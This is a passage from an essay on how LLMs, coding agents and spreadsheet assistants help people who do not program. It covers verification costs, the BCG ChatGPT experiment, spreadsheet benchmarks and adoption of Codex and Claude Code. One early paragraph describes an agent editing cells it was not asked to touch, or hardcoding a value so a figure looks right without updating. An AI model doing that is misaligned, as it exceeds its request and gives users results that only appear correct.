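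The model can instead write a spreadsheet formula that uses the cells of the earlier sheet, such as B3\*(1+B1)^2\*(1-B2)-D5. Excel does the arithmetic and recalculates when the manager types another growth rate into B1. Somebody who knows that ^ means "to the power of" could now see the same mistake as a 3 where there should be a 2. The manager also has to check that each reference points to the right cell, which is harder in one long formula than in the original sheet, where sales and costs are on separate rows.

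An LLM can also write a program, often in Python, and run it. The program is like the earlier six-line BASIC program, except that the manager can ask the LLM to change the code. A manager with a copy of the program and somewhere to run it can rerun it on new data, but few managers can read Python.

A program can also run without an error message and still answer the wrong question. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) reproduces a case in which somebody asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, and the model's code counted the games that New Orleans had hosted. Even a reader who knows no Python might have noticed the words "Host City" in the code.

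Finally, an LLM can work as an agent that opens a workbook, edits it and looks at the results over many steps. The manager gets a spreadsheet model to rerun and can click on any cell to see its formula. But the agent may change cells the manager did not ask about, or make the right change in the wrong way. If fixed costs rise to 30,000 in the third year, the agent should type 30000 into D5. Typing 20176 into D6 would show the same profit today, but that figure would not update when growth changed.

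| What the LLM provides | What the user can rerun | What the user can inspect | What the user must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure in text | Nothing | Any working in the reply | Assumptions and arithmetic, every time |
| A formula | The formula, with new inputs | The formula | References and logic |
| A program | The program, with new data | The code, if they can read it | Choice of data, and logic |
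| An edited workbook | The whole model | Every formula, one cell at a time | The changes, and that nothing else changed |

In practice these overlap, because a chatbot may write and run a program and then report the result in a sentence. The arithmetic is then probably right, but a user who doesn't open the code sees only the reported figure.

If a model can be rerun, users can also do some checks without reading its formulas. At 100% growth, sales double every year, so third-year sales must be 400,000 and profit 135,000. A model that applied growth once too often would show a profit of 295,000. If a chatbot works out the same case in text, the check covers only that reply, because the chatbot may calculate the next one differently.

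### What checking costs

The earlier cost comparison between a specialist and a spreadsheet can include an LLM if it also counts verification cost, the time and skill needed to find out whether a result is right. Suppose asking for one answer in text costs *a* and checking it costs *v*, so *n* variants cost *n*(*a* + *v*). For a workbook built by an agent, the manager pays *A* to describe and revise it, *V* to check it once, and *r* for each run, which comes to *A* + *V* + *nr*. The two totals are equal when

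*n* = (*A* + *V*) / (*a* + *v* − *r*)

The manager's time is worth $25 an hour, as before, and the other figures are again invented. Asking for a text answer takes 12 minutes and checking it by hand takes 48, so each variant costs $25. The workbook takes two hours to describe and revise and six hours to check, which costs $200. Each run then costs $5, a saving of $20 per variant, so the workbook breaks even at 200/20, or 10 variants.

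In the table, the manager's own spreadsheet has the initial cost of $1,667 calculated earlier, which includes testing. The specialist's fee includes testing too.

| Variants | Specialist | Manager's own spreadsheet | Text answers from an LLM | Workbook from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $1,672 | $25 | $205 |
| 6 | $1,200 | $1,697 | $150 | $230 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $1,717 | $250 | $250 |
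| 20 | $4,000 | $1,767 | $500 | $300 |

On these figures, checking accounts for three-quarters of the workbook's initial cost and four-fifths of the cost of each text answer. Without checking, text would always be cheaper, at $5 a variant compared with $50 plus $5 a variant for the workbook. So the main financial reason to ask for a workbook is that it needs checking only once.

The estimate of six hours for checking applies only if the manager can already read formulas. If the manager first has to spend 20 hours learning how, the workbook costs $700 before the first run and becomes cheaper than text answers only after 35 variants. It is still cheaper than a spreadsheet built without help, but by much less.

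Checking isn't always worth the time. Suppose the workbook has a 10% chance of containing a serious error, and the manager would find 63% of such errors, as people working alone did in Panko's experiment. Six hours of checking would then pay for itself only if an error would cost more than about $2,400. Skipping the check is therefore reasonable for a holiday budget but hard to justify for a company's loan application.

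### Consultants doing data science

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, tested whether ChatGPT lets people do analysis they have not learned to do. In the spring of 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned 986 consultants to two groups, as they report in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. One group could use ChatGPT with the model GPT-4 and had 15 to 20 minutes of training in asking it technical questions. The other was trained for the same time in using Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions.

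More than 60% of participants had never written code or knew only the basics. Each worked on two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each:

- Cleaning and combining two datasets in Python to find the five customers with the highest average cost.
- Finding faults in an analysis plan of the kind an AI might suggest, interpreting charts and calculating probabilities.
- Building a model to predict international football results, as the basis for an investment strategy.

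BCG's data scientists and OpenAI's economists had written the tasks so that ChatGPT was a useful guide but got the answer wrong if the participant left everything to it. Another 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI as a benchmark, and the scores below are in percentage points relative to their average.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | With ChatGPT, already comfortable with coding |
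|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | −5 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | −5 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | −20 |

These are large gains, but the coding score is the share of ten steps that a participant got right. Only five people with ChatGPT completed all ten, out of the 167 who submitted the task, and nobody without it did. The manager in the forecast example needs the final profit to be right, so getting nine steps right and one wrong would not help. The time limit probably held some people back, and the data scientists would presumably have done better with ChatGPT too.

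The statistics task comes closest to testing how well people check an AI's work, since participants had to find faults in an AI's suggestions. Those with ChatGPT did this better, so people can use LLMs both to produce work and to check it, even in a field they don't know well.

Afterwards, all participants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the group that had used it earlier did no better than the other. Wiles and colleagues conclude that people retained little or no knowledge, and compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, which strengthens the wearer only while it is on. But both groups had spent up to three hours on similar problems, so both may have learned something. The result is good evidence that, at least over an afternoon, using ChatGPT taught people no more than searching the web did.

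The participants also became worse at judging what ChatGPT could do. For four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, such as choosing the best next move in noughts and crosses, people who had used it rated its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than those who had not. People are less likely to check an answer they expect to be right. The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, acknowledged that employees may not know enough to notice when the tool is wrong.

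About half of the consultants dropped out before finishing two tasks, but the rates were similar in both groups, and the main results held up when the researchers adjusted for the dropouts. Several of the researchers worked for BCG and one worked for OpenAI. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models could probably do much more of this work without help. That would raise the scores, but it would not by itself make consultants better at spotting the remaining mistakes.

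### Help one step at a time

The BCG tasks came with detailed instructions, whereas real users often don't know how to break a problem down. Liang, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested TableTalk, an agent that leads people through building a spreadsheet. It first asks what the user needs, shows a draft table in the chat, and then builds the sheet in small pieces. After each piece it suggests three possible next steps.

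Twenty regular Excel users tried TableTalk and the version of Microsoft's Copilot then available in Excel, for 15 minutes each. One task was to count the students who earned each overall grade, using weighted marks. The other was to add up the hours worked for clients in a month, with a higher rate after ten hours. Liang and colleagues had made the tasks too long for the time and, as they expected, nobody finished either one.

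Six other spreadsheet users then compared pairs of the unfinished sheets and chose the one they would rather continue. They preferred the TableTalk version in 42 of 60 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 60 separate tests, because the comparisons used each of only 40 sheets several times. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, but Microsoft also makes the product that users chose less often.

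Correctness improved less clearly than overall finish. When judges commented on whether the formulas and other functions worked, half of their comments on TableTalk sheets were positive, compared with 37% for Copilot. Some Copilot sheets contained fixed numbers where there should have been formulas.

With TableTalk, participants wrote more about what the spreadsheet had to do and gave fewer commands about particular columns. This could have helped the Minnesota agencies that couldn't settle on a design, because they would have seen a draft after the first few sentences. Participants also spent nearly two minutes less thinking about what to do or checking what the agent had done. The researchers count this as a benefit, and participants did find the work less mentally demanding. But it would be a loss if people checked less, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction came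 from checking.

Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred TableTalk, and 16 would have if it had been as fast as Copilot. Several liked Copilot's buttons for accepting and undoing each change, and one said it was important to "feel like you're in control". People who approve changes one at a time also get more chances to notice a mistake, though they may soon approve them without checking.

### From forum questions to whole workbooks

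In 2025 the best LLMs still made frequent mistakes with spreadsheets. For *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), Thorne gave about twenty models one attempt at each problem in a set. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a weighted average score of 0.667 out of 1 on six of the problems. ICAEW, an accountants' institute, described this as two-thirds right in *The best and worst GenAIs for spreadsheets* (2025).

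The results varied a lot from problem to problem. Gemini found all 12 errors that Thorne had planted in a simple profit and loss sheet, while Microsoft's Copilot found four. On a harder sheet, which classified triangles, the best model earned three of the eight points available for finding and fixing four errors.

Some of the marking is debatable. Thorne says in one place that the "bank method" of calculating interest treats every month as 30 days, and in another that it uses the actual number of days. Interest for a 31-day month on a $100,000 loan at 6% would be $500 by the first definition and $516.67 by the second, and he accepted both kinds of answer. The ambiguity is realistic, because a user who doesn't know the bank's convention can't check the formula either.

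These scores are now history. Ma, Zhang and colleagues, in *SpreadsheetBench*, had collected 912 questions from Excel forums, and their public ranking gives a longer record. In October 2025, Shortcut (2025), which makes an Excel agent, led it with 59.25%. By mid-2026 the top score on the full set was 70.48%. On a subset of 400 questions that experts had reviewed, agents did much better:

| Test | Best score | Date |
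|---|---|---|
| Thorne's problems, with partial credit | 67% | 2025 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 59% | October 2025 |
| SpreadsheetBench, all 912 questions | 70% | Mid-2026 |
| SpreadsheetBench, 400 reviewed questions | at least 92.5% | July 2026 |
| *SpreadsheetBench 2*, whole business workbooks | 35% | March 2026 |
| *GDP.xlsx*, questions about whole workbooks | 38% | September 2026 |

The 92.5% comes from GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*. The company sells a spreadsheet assistant and ranked second at the time. The jump from 70% partly reflects the removal of ambiguous questions, so not all of it is progress. Still, the best agents can now answer most of the questions people used to ask on Excel forums.

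Asking the same question twice can give different results. The spreadsheet company GRID reports running one agent five times on the same 100 questions (Sigurðarson, 2026, *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*). The agent passed 12 of the questions in some runs and failed them in others. Users can quickly check an answer by asking again, because if the two answers disagree, at least one must be wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the answer is right, since both attempts may have misread the question in the same way.

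Real workbooks are much harder for language models. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has 321 tasks, mostly financial, in which an agent has to complete a spreadsheet model, repair one or make charts. The average task covers about 12 sheets and requires changes to 594 cells. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, 34.89%, but scored only 12% on repairs.

In the financial modelling tasks, Claude got about 90% of the required cells right but completed only 34% of the tasks without any error. Much of this gap arises because small error rates build up over many cells, as calculated earlier. A person with a 0.4% chance of error in each of 594 cells would have about a 9% chance of a perfect result, if the errors were independent. Somebody still has to find the wrong cells in a workbook that fails, but the workbook may still be useful, and an unaided employee might not have done better.

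In one banking model, Claude wrote formulas that were correct by the textbook but referred to the wrong rows in the workbook. Only 4.1% of the cells it had to fill in were right. A manager who checked only whether the formulas made financial sense might have approved them.

The models in that test date from early 2026. In September, *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested newer ones on 70 questions that professionals might ask a colleague about a workbook or data file. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement on an expert's list. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts, and the median across the 20 model settings was 19.3%.

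The professionals who wrote these questions based them on work where AI had already failed them, so the scores understate how well the models do on ordinary office questions. In the four failed attempts that Garre and colleagues examined, the model had missed evidence that was in the file. When asked for the codes that mark patients who can't leave home, GPT-6 Astra gave three correct codes and left out the other five. Another model found six of the nine tenancies it needed and missed the three listed on a separate sheet.

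Every item in those two answers was correct, so a user who checked each one would have found nothing wrong. Panko's experiments had shown that people also leave things out of spreadsheets they build themselves. But someone who built the workbook may at least remember that it has another sheet, which a user who has only asked a question may never open.

### AI assistants inside Excel

An assistant inside the spreadsheet should make checking easier, because the user can see the data and formulas next to the answer. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* describes three modes. In editing mode Copilot changes the workbook directly, in plan mode the user can agree on a plan first, and in chat mode the replies stay in the chat. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer Claude and ChatGPT for Excel.

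Building assistants into Excel does not seem to make them more accurate. *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports manual tests of four such products on 30 difficult tasks. Claude for Excel did best, at 15.4%, and none of the four beat the leading models working with a few general tools. Thirty tasks are too few for a precise ranking, and the products have probably changed since.

Microsoft also tried putting an LLM into spreadsheet formulas. A user could type =COPILOT("Classify sentiment", B2:B100) to label 99 customer comments as positive or negative. But in *COPILOT Function*, Microsoft told users to avoid the function for numerical calculations and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that had to be accurate or reproducible. According to ITPro's *Microsoft touts new Copilot features in Excel*, the company also warned against using it for tasks with legal, regulatory or compliance implications.

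This was sensible advice. People expect a spreadsheet formula to calculate its result, but a COPILOT formula returned text generated by an LLM. It looked like any other formula, and clicking on the cell showed only the request, not how the LLM had reached its answer. This hardly matters for sorting comments, because no exact formula exists and a user can read a sample of the labels. A profit forecast needs arithmetic that Excel already does reliably, so there is no reason to use an LLM for it.

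Excel's COPILOT function never got beyond Microsoft's test versions. Office Watch's *Microsoft Drops Excel COPILOT()* reports that users could not create new COPILOT formulas after September 14, 2026. Microsoft gave no technical reason for dropping it, so the decision isn't evidence that the function was too inaccurate.

An agent can also damage a workbook when it saves the file. In November 2026 GRID, Sigurðarson's company, described how this can damage an Excel data table, which shows a result under many combinations of two assumptions. Many agents write Excel files with a programming library that can't calculate formulas, then use LibreOffice, a free office suite, to calculate the results. If LibreOffice also saves the file, Excel may report a problem and offer to repair it. The repair turns every result in the data table into a fixed number.

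This has the same effect as typing over a formula by hand, but across a whole table at once. GRID sells a competing calculation engine, so it has a commercial interest in publicising the problem, but users can easily test for it by changing one input and seeing whether the table updates.

### Do users still need to see the code?

Sarkar asked in 2023 whether people who don't program would have any use for code, including spreadsheet formulas, once an LLM could write it for them. He gave eight reasons why they might, and considered which would last as the models improved.

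The most obvious reason was that the models made mistakes, so users might have to correct the code themselves. Better models would make this less common, but Sarkar expected people to ask for more complicated things as the simple ones became easy. He also doubted that falling back on code would help much, since people who already find code difficult are unlikely to cope with the cases the model gets wrong.

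Two other reasons were control over how the computer does a calculation and the feeling of being in charge. Sarkar thought designers could provide both without code, for instance by letting users divide a request into smaller steps. The TableTalk participants who missed Copilot's buttons wanted this kind of control, which didn't require them to read a formula.

Knowing some code also teaches people what a computer can do for them, which helps with the difficulty Benedict Evans raised about chatbots. An LLM could do some of this teaching, as TableTalk did by suggesting next steps.

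Sarkar's next three reasons, explanation, debugging and trust, are all about checking. He pointed out that a user may find an off-by-one error much easier to spot in code than in a conversation. A user who sees SUM in a formula knows that the addition will be right, because Microsoft has tested the function and it works the same way every time. An LLM can describe its code in plain language, but the description may be wrong. Sarkar thought better models alone were unlikely to remove this advantage of code.

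His last reason was that writing a sufficiently exact request might itself be a kind of programming. The forecast gives some support for this, because "Sales grow by 12% a year for three years" could mean two increases or three, and a manager who wants the right answer has to specify which.

The evidence since 2023 favours the reasons about checking. The models have become much better at writing formulas, but they still produce workbooks in which a few cells are wrong, and somebody has to find them. Formulas have an advantage over Python here because many more office workers can read them. That seems a good reason for an agent to put a budget in a spreadsheet even when a program would do the calculation equally well.

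But Sarkar also noted that users often accept code that is wrong or incomplete if it does part of the job, and correct the rest by hand. Many of their calculations are needed only once, and an LLM can do those directly, without producing code. This becomes a problem when a one-off calculation has to be repeated. A manager may be content with a single sentence about next year's profit, but if the board wants the figure every month, somebody has to turn that sentence into a calculation they can run again.

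## People who do not program building their own software, 2025 to 2026

Many repetitive office jobs involve rules more than arithmetic. In *Spreadsheets were the original agentic coding*, ddrake imagines a hospital employee called Lisa, who sorts medical procedures into the billing codes that American insurers require. Most insurers want code A for an appendectomy, but insurer B rejects the claim unless it has code C with sub-code D. Lisa has learned a huge number of these exceptions, and she corrects each claim by hand. With a coding agent, she could describe the rules in ordinary language and get a program that applies them.

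### From a request to a program

An LLM produces only text, so a coding agent combines it with software that carries out the commands the LLM writes, such as commands to open a file or run a program. The software adds each result to the LLM's input, and the LLM then writes the next command. This repeats until the LLM writes a reply to the user instead.

For Lisa, this might go as follows:

1. She asks for a small program in which she can enter a procedure and an insurer and get the right code. She also supplies last month's claims, with her corrections.
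2. The agent reads the claims and lists the exceptions it finds. Lisa adds any that are missing.
3. The agent writes the program and runs it. If the program stops with an error message, the message goes into the LLM's input, and the LLM rewrites the faulty lines.
4. The agent runs the program on last month's claims and compares the results with Lisa's corrections.
5. Lisa tries a few claims herself and asks for changes.

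The part that deals with appendectomies could be as short as this:

```
exceptions = {"B": "C-D"}
code = exceptions.get(insurer, "A")
```

The first line lists the insurers that want a different code. The second looks up the insurer and uses code A if it isn't on the list. If insurer E later wants code F, Lisa can ask for that, and the agent adds "E": "F" to the first line.

If Lisa types a small b, the program won't find the insurer on the list, so it will use code A and the insurer will reject the claim. The test in step 4 would not reveal this problem, because last month's claims all had a capital B. A better program would warn her about any insurer not on the list, but she may not have thought to ask for a warning.

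Users leave many decisions of this kind to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an LLM to classify about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. How to handle an unknown insurer affects whether the hospital gets paid, even though it looks like a technical detail.

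### What the owner can read, change and repair

Lisa could also have put her exceptions in a spreadsheet, with procedures down the side and insurers across the top. The two tools differ mainly in what she can do when something is wrong or has to change:

| | Spreadsheet | Program from a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | Click on a cell | Read the code, or ask the agent to explain it |
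| Changing a rule | Type in a cell | Describe the change to the agent |
| Finding a fault | Follow the references from cell to cell | Try more cases, or ask the agent to look |
| Breaking it by accident | Type over a formula | Ask for a change that also alters something else |
| Keeping it running | Have a spreadsheet program | Have somewhere to run it, and update it when connected systems change |

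The program separates rules from data, as the financial software of the 1970s did. Lisa can't overwrite a rule while entering a claim, which is an advantage over a spreadsheet. But she once again can't read the program she relies on, although she gets changes within minutes instead of months.

In ddrake's example, Lisa also asks for a rule about Dr. Jones, who always writes X when it should be Y. The program then changes every X from Dr. Jones to Y. If the doctor later learns to use X correctly, the program will turn correct codes into wrong ones. In a spreadsheet, Lisa might come across this rule while looking for another one, but in the program she has to remember that it exists. The agent could restore much of the spreadsheet's advantage by keeping all the rules in a table that she can open and edit, but she would have to know that this was worth asking for.

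### How many users are not programmers?

The best figures on users come from the companies that sell these products. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026), published on June 2, reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% of them, or roughly a million people, were knowledge workers other than developers, and over 5% used it mainly for personal purposes. Johnston and colleagues published a more detailed breakdown the same month and put the share of non-developers higher, at roughly 40% of individual accounts and 30% of organisational ones.

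However, these figures don't measure how many users can't program, because an LLM labelled each user by the kind of request they made most often. Lisa would count as a developer if most of her requests were about her program, while a professional programmer who used Codex mostly for memos would not. The labels matched job titles well among OpenAI's own staff, but they are least reliable for an office worker who spends the month building software.

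In a given week, 46% of the million knowledge workers used Codex to write code. These roughly 460,000 people are a starting point for estimating how many people are most like Lisa, though some of them probably knew how to program. VisiCalc had about 700,000 users in early 1984, more than four years after its launch, whereas Codex had been available for only 14 months. However, VisiCalc's users had bought the program and usually a computer.

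Codex has grown a lot since, passing 20 million weekly users in August, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, because OpenAI's July announcements counted Codex together with ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations. The multiples are so large partly because hardly any non-developers used it at the start. Even in June, fewer than 1% of individuals who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks. In organisations the share was 17.3%.

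Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a better method for identifying people who aren't programmers. It inferred each user's occupation from the files and vocabulary in the session and did not treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to find missing clauses in contracts would count as a lawyer. The method produced an occupation for about 70% of sessions. Software and related jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance. Management, sales and law grew fastest among occupations outside software.

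In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved what Anthropic calls verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The two groups achieved at least partial success 89% and 88% of the time, respectively.

The gap is surprisingly small, but lawyers who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than most, and their projects may be easier. A user saying that a program works is also weak evidence that it is correct. Lisa, for example, would have said her program worked after testing it on a few claims with a capital B.

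Knowing the task mattered more than having a software job. When the user seemed to be a novice at the task, sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for intermediate users and above. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if they knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce. This fits von Hippel's theory of sticky information, since the accountant no longer has to explain those rules to a programmer but still has to know them.

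### What they make, and whether they keep it

In a given week, 72% of knowledge workers on Codex were still using it to make things like reports, contracts, images and spreadsheets, while 46% had it write code. Data analysis was the fastest-growing use, but most of it was data labelling, or sorting items into categories.

OpenAI argues that earlier office software made documents easier to produce without reducing the attention needed to read them, so people had more drafts and more reviews. It presents Codex as the solution. But 72% of these users use Codex to make more documents and other files, so it could easily add to the problem.

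The report's examples include tools that people made for themselves. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor, uses scripts to update his course website and estimates that they save him four to five hours a week. Luke Xing built a desktop app that adjusts sound to make up for hearing loss in his left ear. Xing can hear whether the app works, so he can check it without reading code. The seller picked these success stories, but they show that some people use coding agents the way Don Jackson used a spreadsheet, to do a job they already had.

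There is much less evidence on whether people keep using what they build. Anthropic says it can't tell whether people later use the code or throw it away. The number of weekly users can rise even while many give up, if more new users join. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of Codex users who used a "skill", a saved set of instructions for a task, rose from 5.4% in March to 26.6% in June. So some people were repeating tasks, but the figure includes developers and the use of skills that came with the product.

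Even perfect data on who returned to the agent would be hard to interpret. If Lisa's program works, she may not need the agent again until an insurer changes its rules. Someone who returns every day may be repairing a tool that keeps failing. A useful study would have to record how often people run the programs they made.

### Davies changes his mind

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *November Inflection*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, calls the model's combination with Claude Code a key moment and says the Christmas break gave busy people time to try it. By early February, more and more of Dan Davies's friends were evangelistic about Claude Code. Davies concluded in the essay that DeLong introduced that it was now hard to doubt that LLMs would get a killer application, because early adopters were spending money to make applications for themselves.

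Revenue since then supports what he said about spending. Claude Code was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year in February and more than $14 billion a year by June, according to Huxiu. Much of this presumably came from professional programmers and their employers, so it is strong evidence that coding agents are a killer application for programmers, but weaker evidence that they are one for people who do not program.

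VisiCalc won over accountants who had no interest in computers, and to keep growing, coding agents may also have to attract people who do not program. In the four weeks to August 10, an outside tracker put Claude Code's growth at 5.2%, compared with 20.8% for Codex. According to Huxiu, Claude Code grew more slowly because it had already reached most of the developers who were easy to win over.

### Most people are not looking for a tool to build

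Benedict Evans argued in 2024 that somebody has to notice a problem before software can solve it. Coding agents make software much cheaper to build, but Evans (2026), in *AI, tools and transformation*, argues that building it was not the hard part. Almost everybody in Silicon Valley builds tools, so people there overestimate how many others want to. A good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients and cases, not about what software could search documents faster. Even when somebody sees a problem, the right solution often isn't obvious. Many successful software companies came after half a dozen others had tried and failed.

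The history of end-user computing supports Evans's view of how many people will build software. Rockart and Flannery estimated that only about 10% of so-called end users wrote programs for their own needs. But a minority of builders was enough to make spreadsheets important, because colleagues used what they built. For example, Ray's whole finance department used his templates.

Codex's users fit Evans's description too. Outside OpenAI, the average engineer in an organisation produced 26.8% of their combined ChatGPT and Codex output with Codex, compared with 1.9% for the average legal worker. But at OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff, who hardly used Codex in January 2026, produced about 20% of their output with it in early April and 75% within a month after that. OpenAI also reports that more than a quarter of its business staff's work with Codex was engineering or coding.

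So lawyers and recruiters can take up these tools quickly in the right conditions. OpenAI's were unusually good, because it ran training sessions, set no limits on use and employed plenty of engineers who could suggest what to build. Evans describes a similar solution, in which someone who knows what AI can do walks around a law firm and spots opportunities the lawyers have missed. The OpenAI figures support his view of the problem, but they also suggest that training and helpful colleagues could solve more of it than he expects.

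Evans's argument is weaker for tasks like Lisa's. She already knows which job is tedious and what the result should be, and she can use the program without asking anyone else to change. He is more convincing about work that involves many people. An employee with a better idea for paying suppliers can't change how 500 people in five departments do it, however good the program is. Spreadsheets also spread fastest where one person could adopt them alone.

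Evans also expects firms to replace improvised tools once many people depend on them. A firm that hires five graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet, but one that hires thousands buys dedicated software because it needs security, maintenance and somebody to take responsibility. Tasks can also move back to spreadsheets. A consultant told him that half of their jobs involved moving clients from Excel to a database, and the other half involved moving clients from a database to Excel.

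This describes what sensible firms do better than what all firms do. JPMorgan, for example, never automated the spreadsheets behind its risk model.

### BASIC or VisiCalc?

O'Reilly (2026), in *Where Are the “Killer Apps” of AI?*, compares coding agents to BASIC, the language in which Bricklin wrote the first version of VisiCalc. BASIC made programming much easier, but people bought computers for VisiCalc, which Bricklin and Frankston made with such tools. O'Reilly sees the same pattern in the web. Everyone was watching browsers compete, but the most important products turned out to be services such as Amazon, which led a friend of his to buy her first computer. He calls coding agents "plumbing" and suspects that AI's killer app has yet to appear, though he allows that it may have been ChatGPT or Claude Code.

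Coding agents are closer to VisiCalc than to BASIC in how they handle exceptions, an important difference that the comparison with BASIC misses. Exceptions were easy to enter in VisiCalc but hard to add to a BASIC program, and users can describe them to a coding agent. VisiCalc was also a way of building things, since it came with an empty grid in which customers made their own forecasts.

People who worked with figures all day, like Joel Skolnick, knew at once what to put in a spreadsheet's grid. A coding agent starts with an empty text box and can make almost anything, so newcomers get much less of a hint about what to type. This is a good reason to expect products for particular jobs to reach people who would never open a coding agent.

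O'Reilly points out that Netscape, an early browser company, made money only briefly before businesses built on the web became more valuable. The companies that make the models are doing well so far. At the end of July, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year and OpenAI more than $40 billion, according to Huxiu. These figures are consistent with O'Reilly's forecast, because much of Anthropic's revenue comes from selling access to its models, including to companies that build products with them. His forecast also has no date, so it will be hard to disprove.

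### Can firms keep these tools under control?

Davies also warned in the essay that if coding agents become a "super-Excel", people may never reach the limit of what they can do without specialists. With Excel, they eventually reach it when a workbook becomes too large and complicated to manage, and they give up and call the IT department.

Excel's limits never very reliably prompted people to call in specialists. The average spreadsheet in the two organisations that Panko mentions had thousands of formulas, so people could build large spreadsheets before they gave up. When Public Health England reached an actual limit, on the number of rows, Covid cases went missing.

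Still, people are giving agents much larger jobs. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who made at least one request for work that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. That change is too large to dismiss, although an LLM judged how long the work would take and most of these users were developers.

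Davies imagined firms trying to stuff 200 small applications "into a trenchcoat so they can pretend to be a system". One problem is duplicated data. Suppose Lisa and nine colleagues each have their own program with a copy of the insurers' rules. When insurer E changes a code, each person has a 95% chance of updating their copy in time. The chance that all ten copies are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With a single shared table, it would be 95%. Copied spreadsheets have the same problem, and agents could worsen it by making it so easy to build another program.

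Security faults are harder for the owner to notice. If Lisa's program runs on her own computer and stores no patient names, there is little to steal. If it is a website that holds patients' records, it needs a login that keeps strangers out, but Lisa would see the same results whether or not the login worked. Careless use of spreadsheets also leaks data. Davies mentions marketing departments that email customers' details to an agency they want to try, though the sender at least knows that they sent the file.

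ddrake considers the objection that a program that can do anything is a different kind of risk from a spreadsheet, and replies that people have often mistaken differences of scale for differences of kind, as with computers that play chess or Go. This is a weak reply. How people judged chess programs has no bearing on whether Lisa's program can delete the hospital's records, which depends on what the hospital allows it to do. Giving it read-only access would remove that particular danger.

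The usage studies by OpenAI and Anthropic don't count security faults or duplicated data, so they can't show how common these problems are. Anthropic's study does measure repairs. Over the whole study period, 26% of Claude Code sessions went to fixing something broken and 25% to writing something new. The share spent on fixing fell from 33% in October to 19% in April, which could mean that the models were making fewer mistakes. But people were still doing more repairs in April than in October if the total number of sessions grew by more than about 74%. That much growth seems likely, because Claude Code's revenue roughly quadrupled between February and the end of April alone.

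Repairs often go badly when the user doesn't understand the task. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Davies left open whether AI can clear up its own messes at a reasonable cost. That cost probably depends more on people's time than on the price of the AI. As an invented example, suppose a firm has 200 small programs that each need two changes a year, and staff time costs $50 an hour. If each program's owner takes half an hour to describe a change and check the result, the changes take 200 hours and cost $10,000 a year. If the owners have left, and someone else needs three hours per change because they first have to work out what the program is supposed to do, the cost is $60,000. In that case, the AI would have to charge $150 per change to cost as much as the staff time.

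Firms could also pay specialists to review these programs. According to ddrake, the programmer Steve Yegge expects firms to need more junior engineers to do this, because so many people without technical training will be producing code. Such review would be sensible, but firms had the same reason to hire people to check spreadsheets and mostly didn't. They may be more willing to have programmers rebuild the few tools that matter most, since agents make that work cheaper too.

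Some of the knowledge needed to repair a program is not in its code. If Lisa leaves, her successor can ask an agent how the program handles codes from Dr. Jones, but has to ask Dr. Jones whether that rule is still right.
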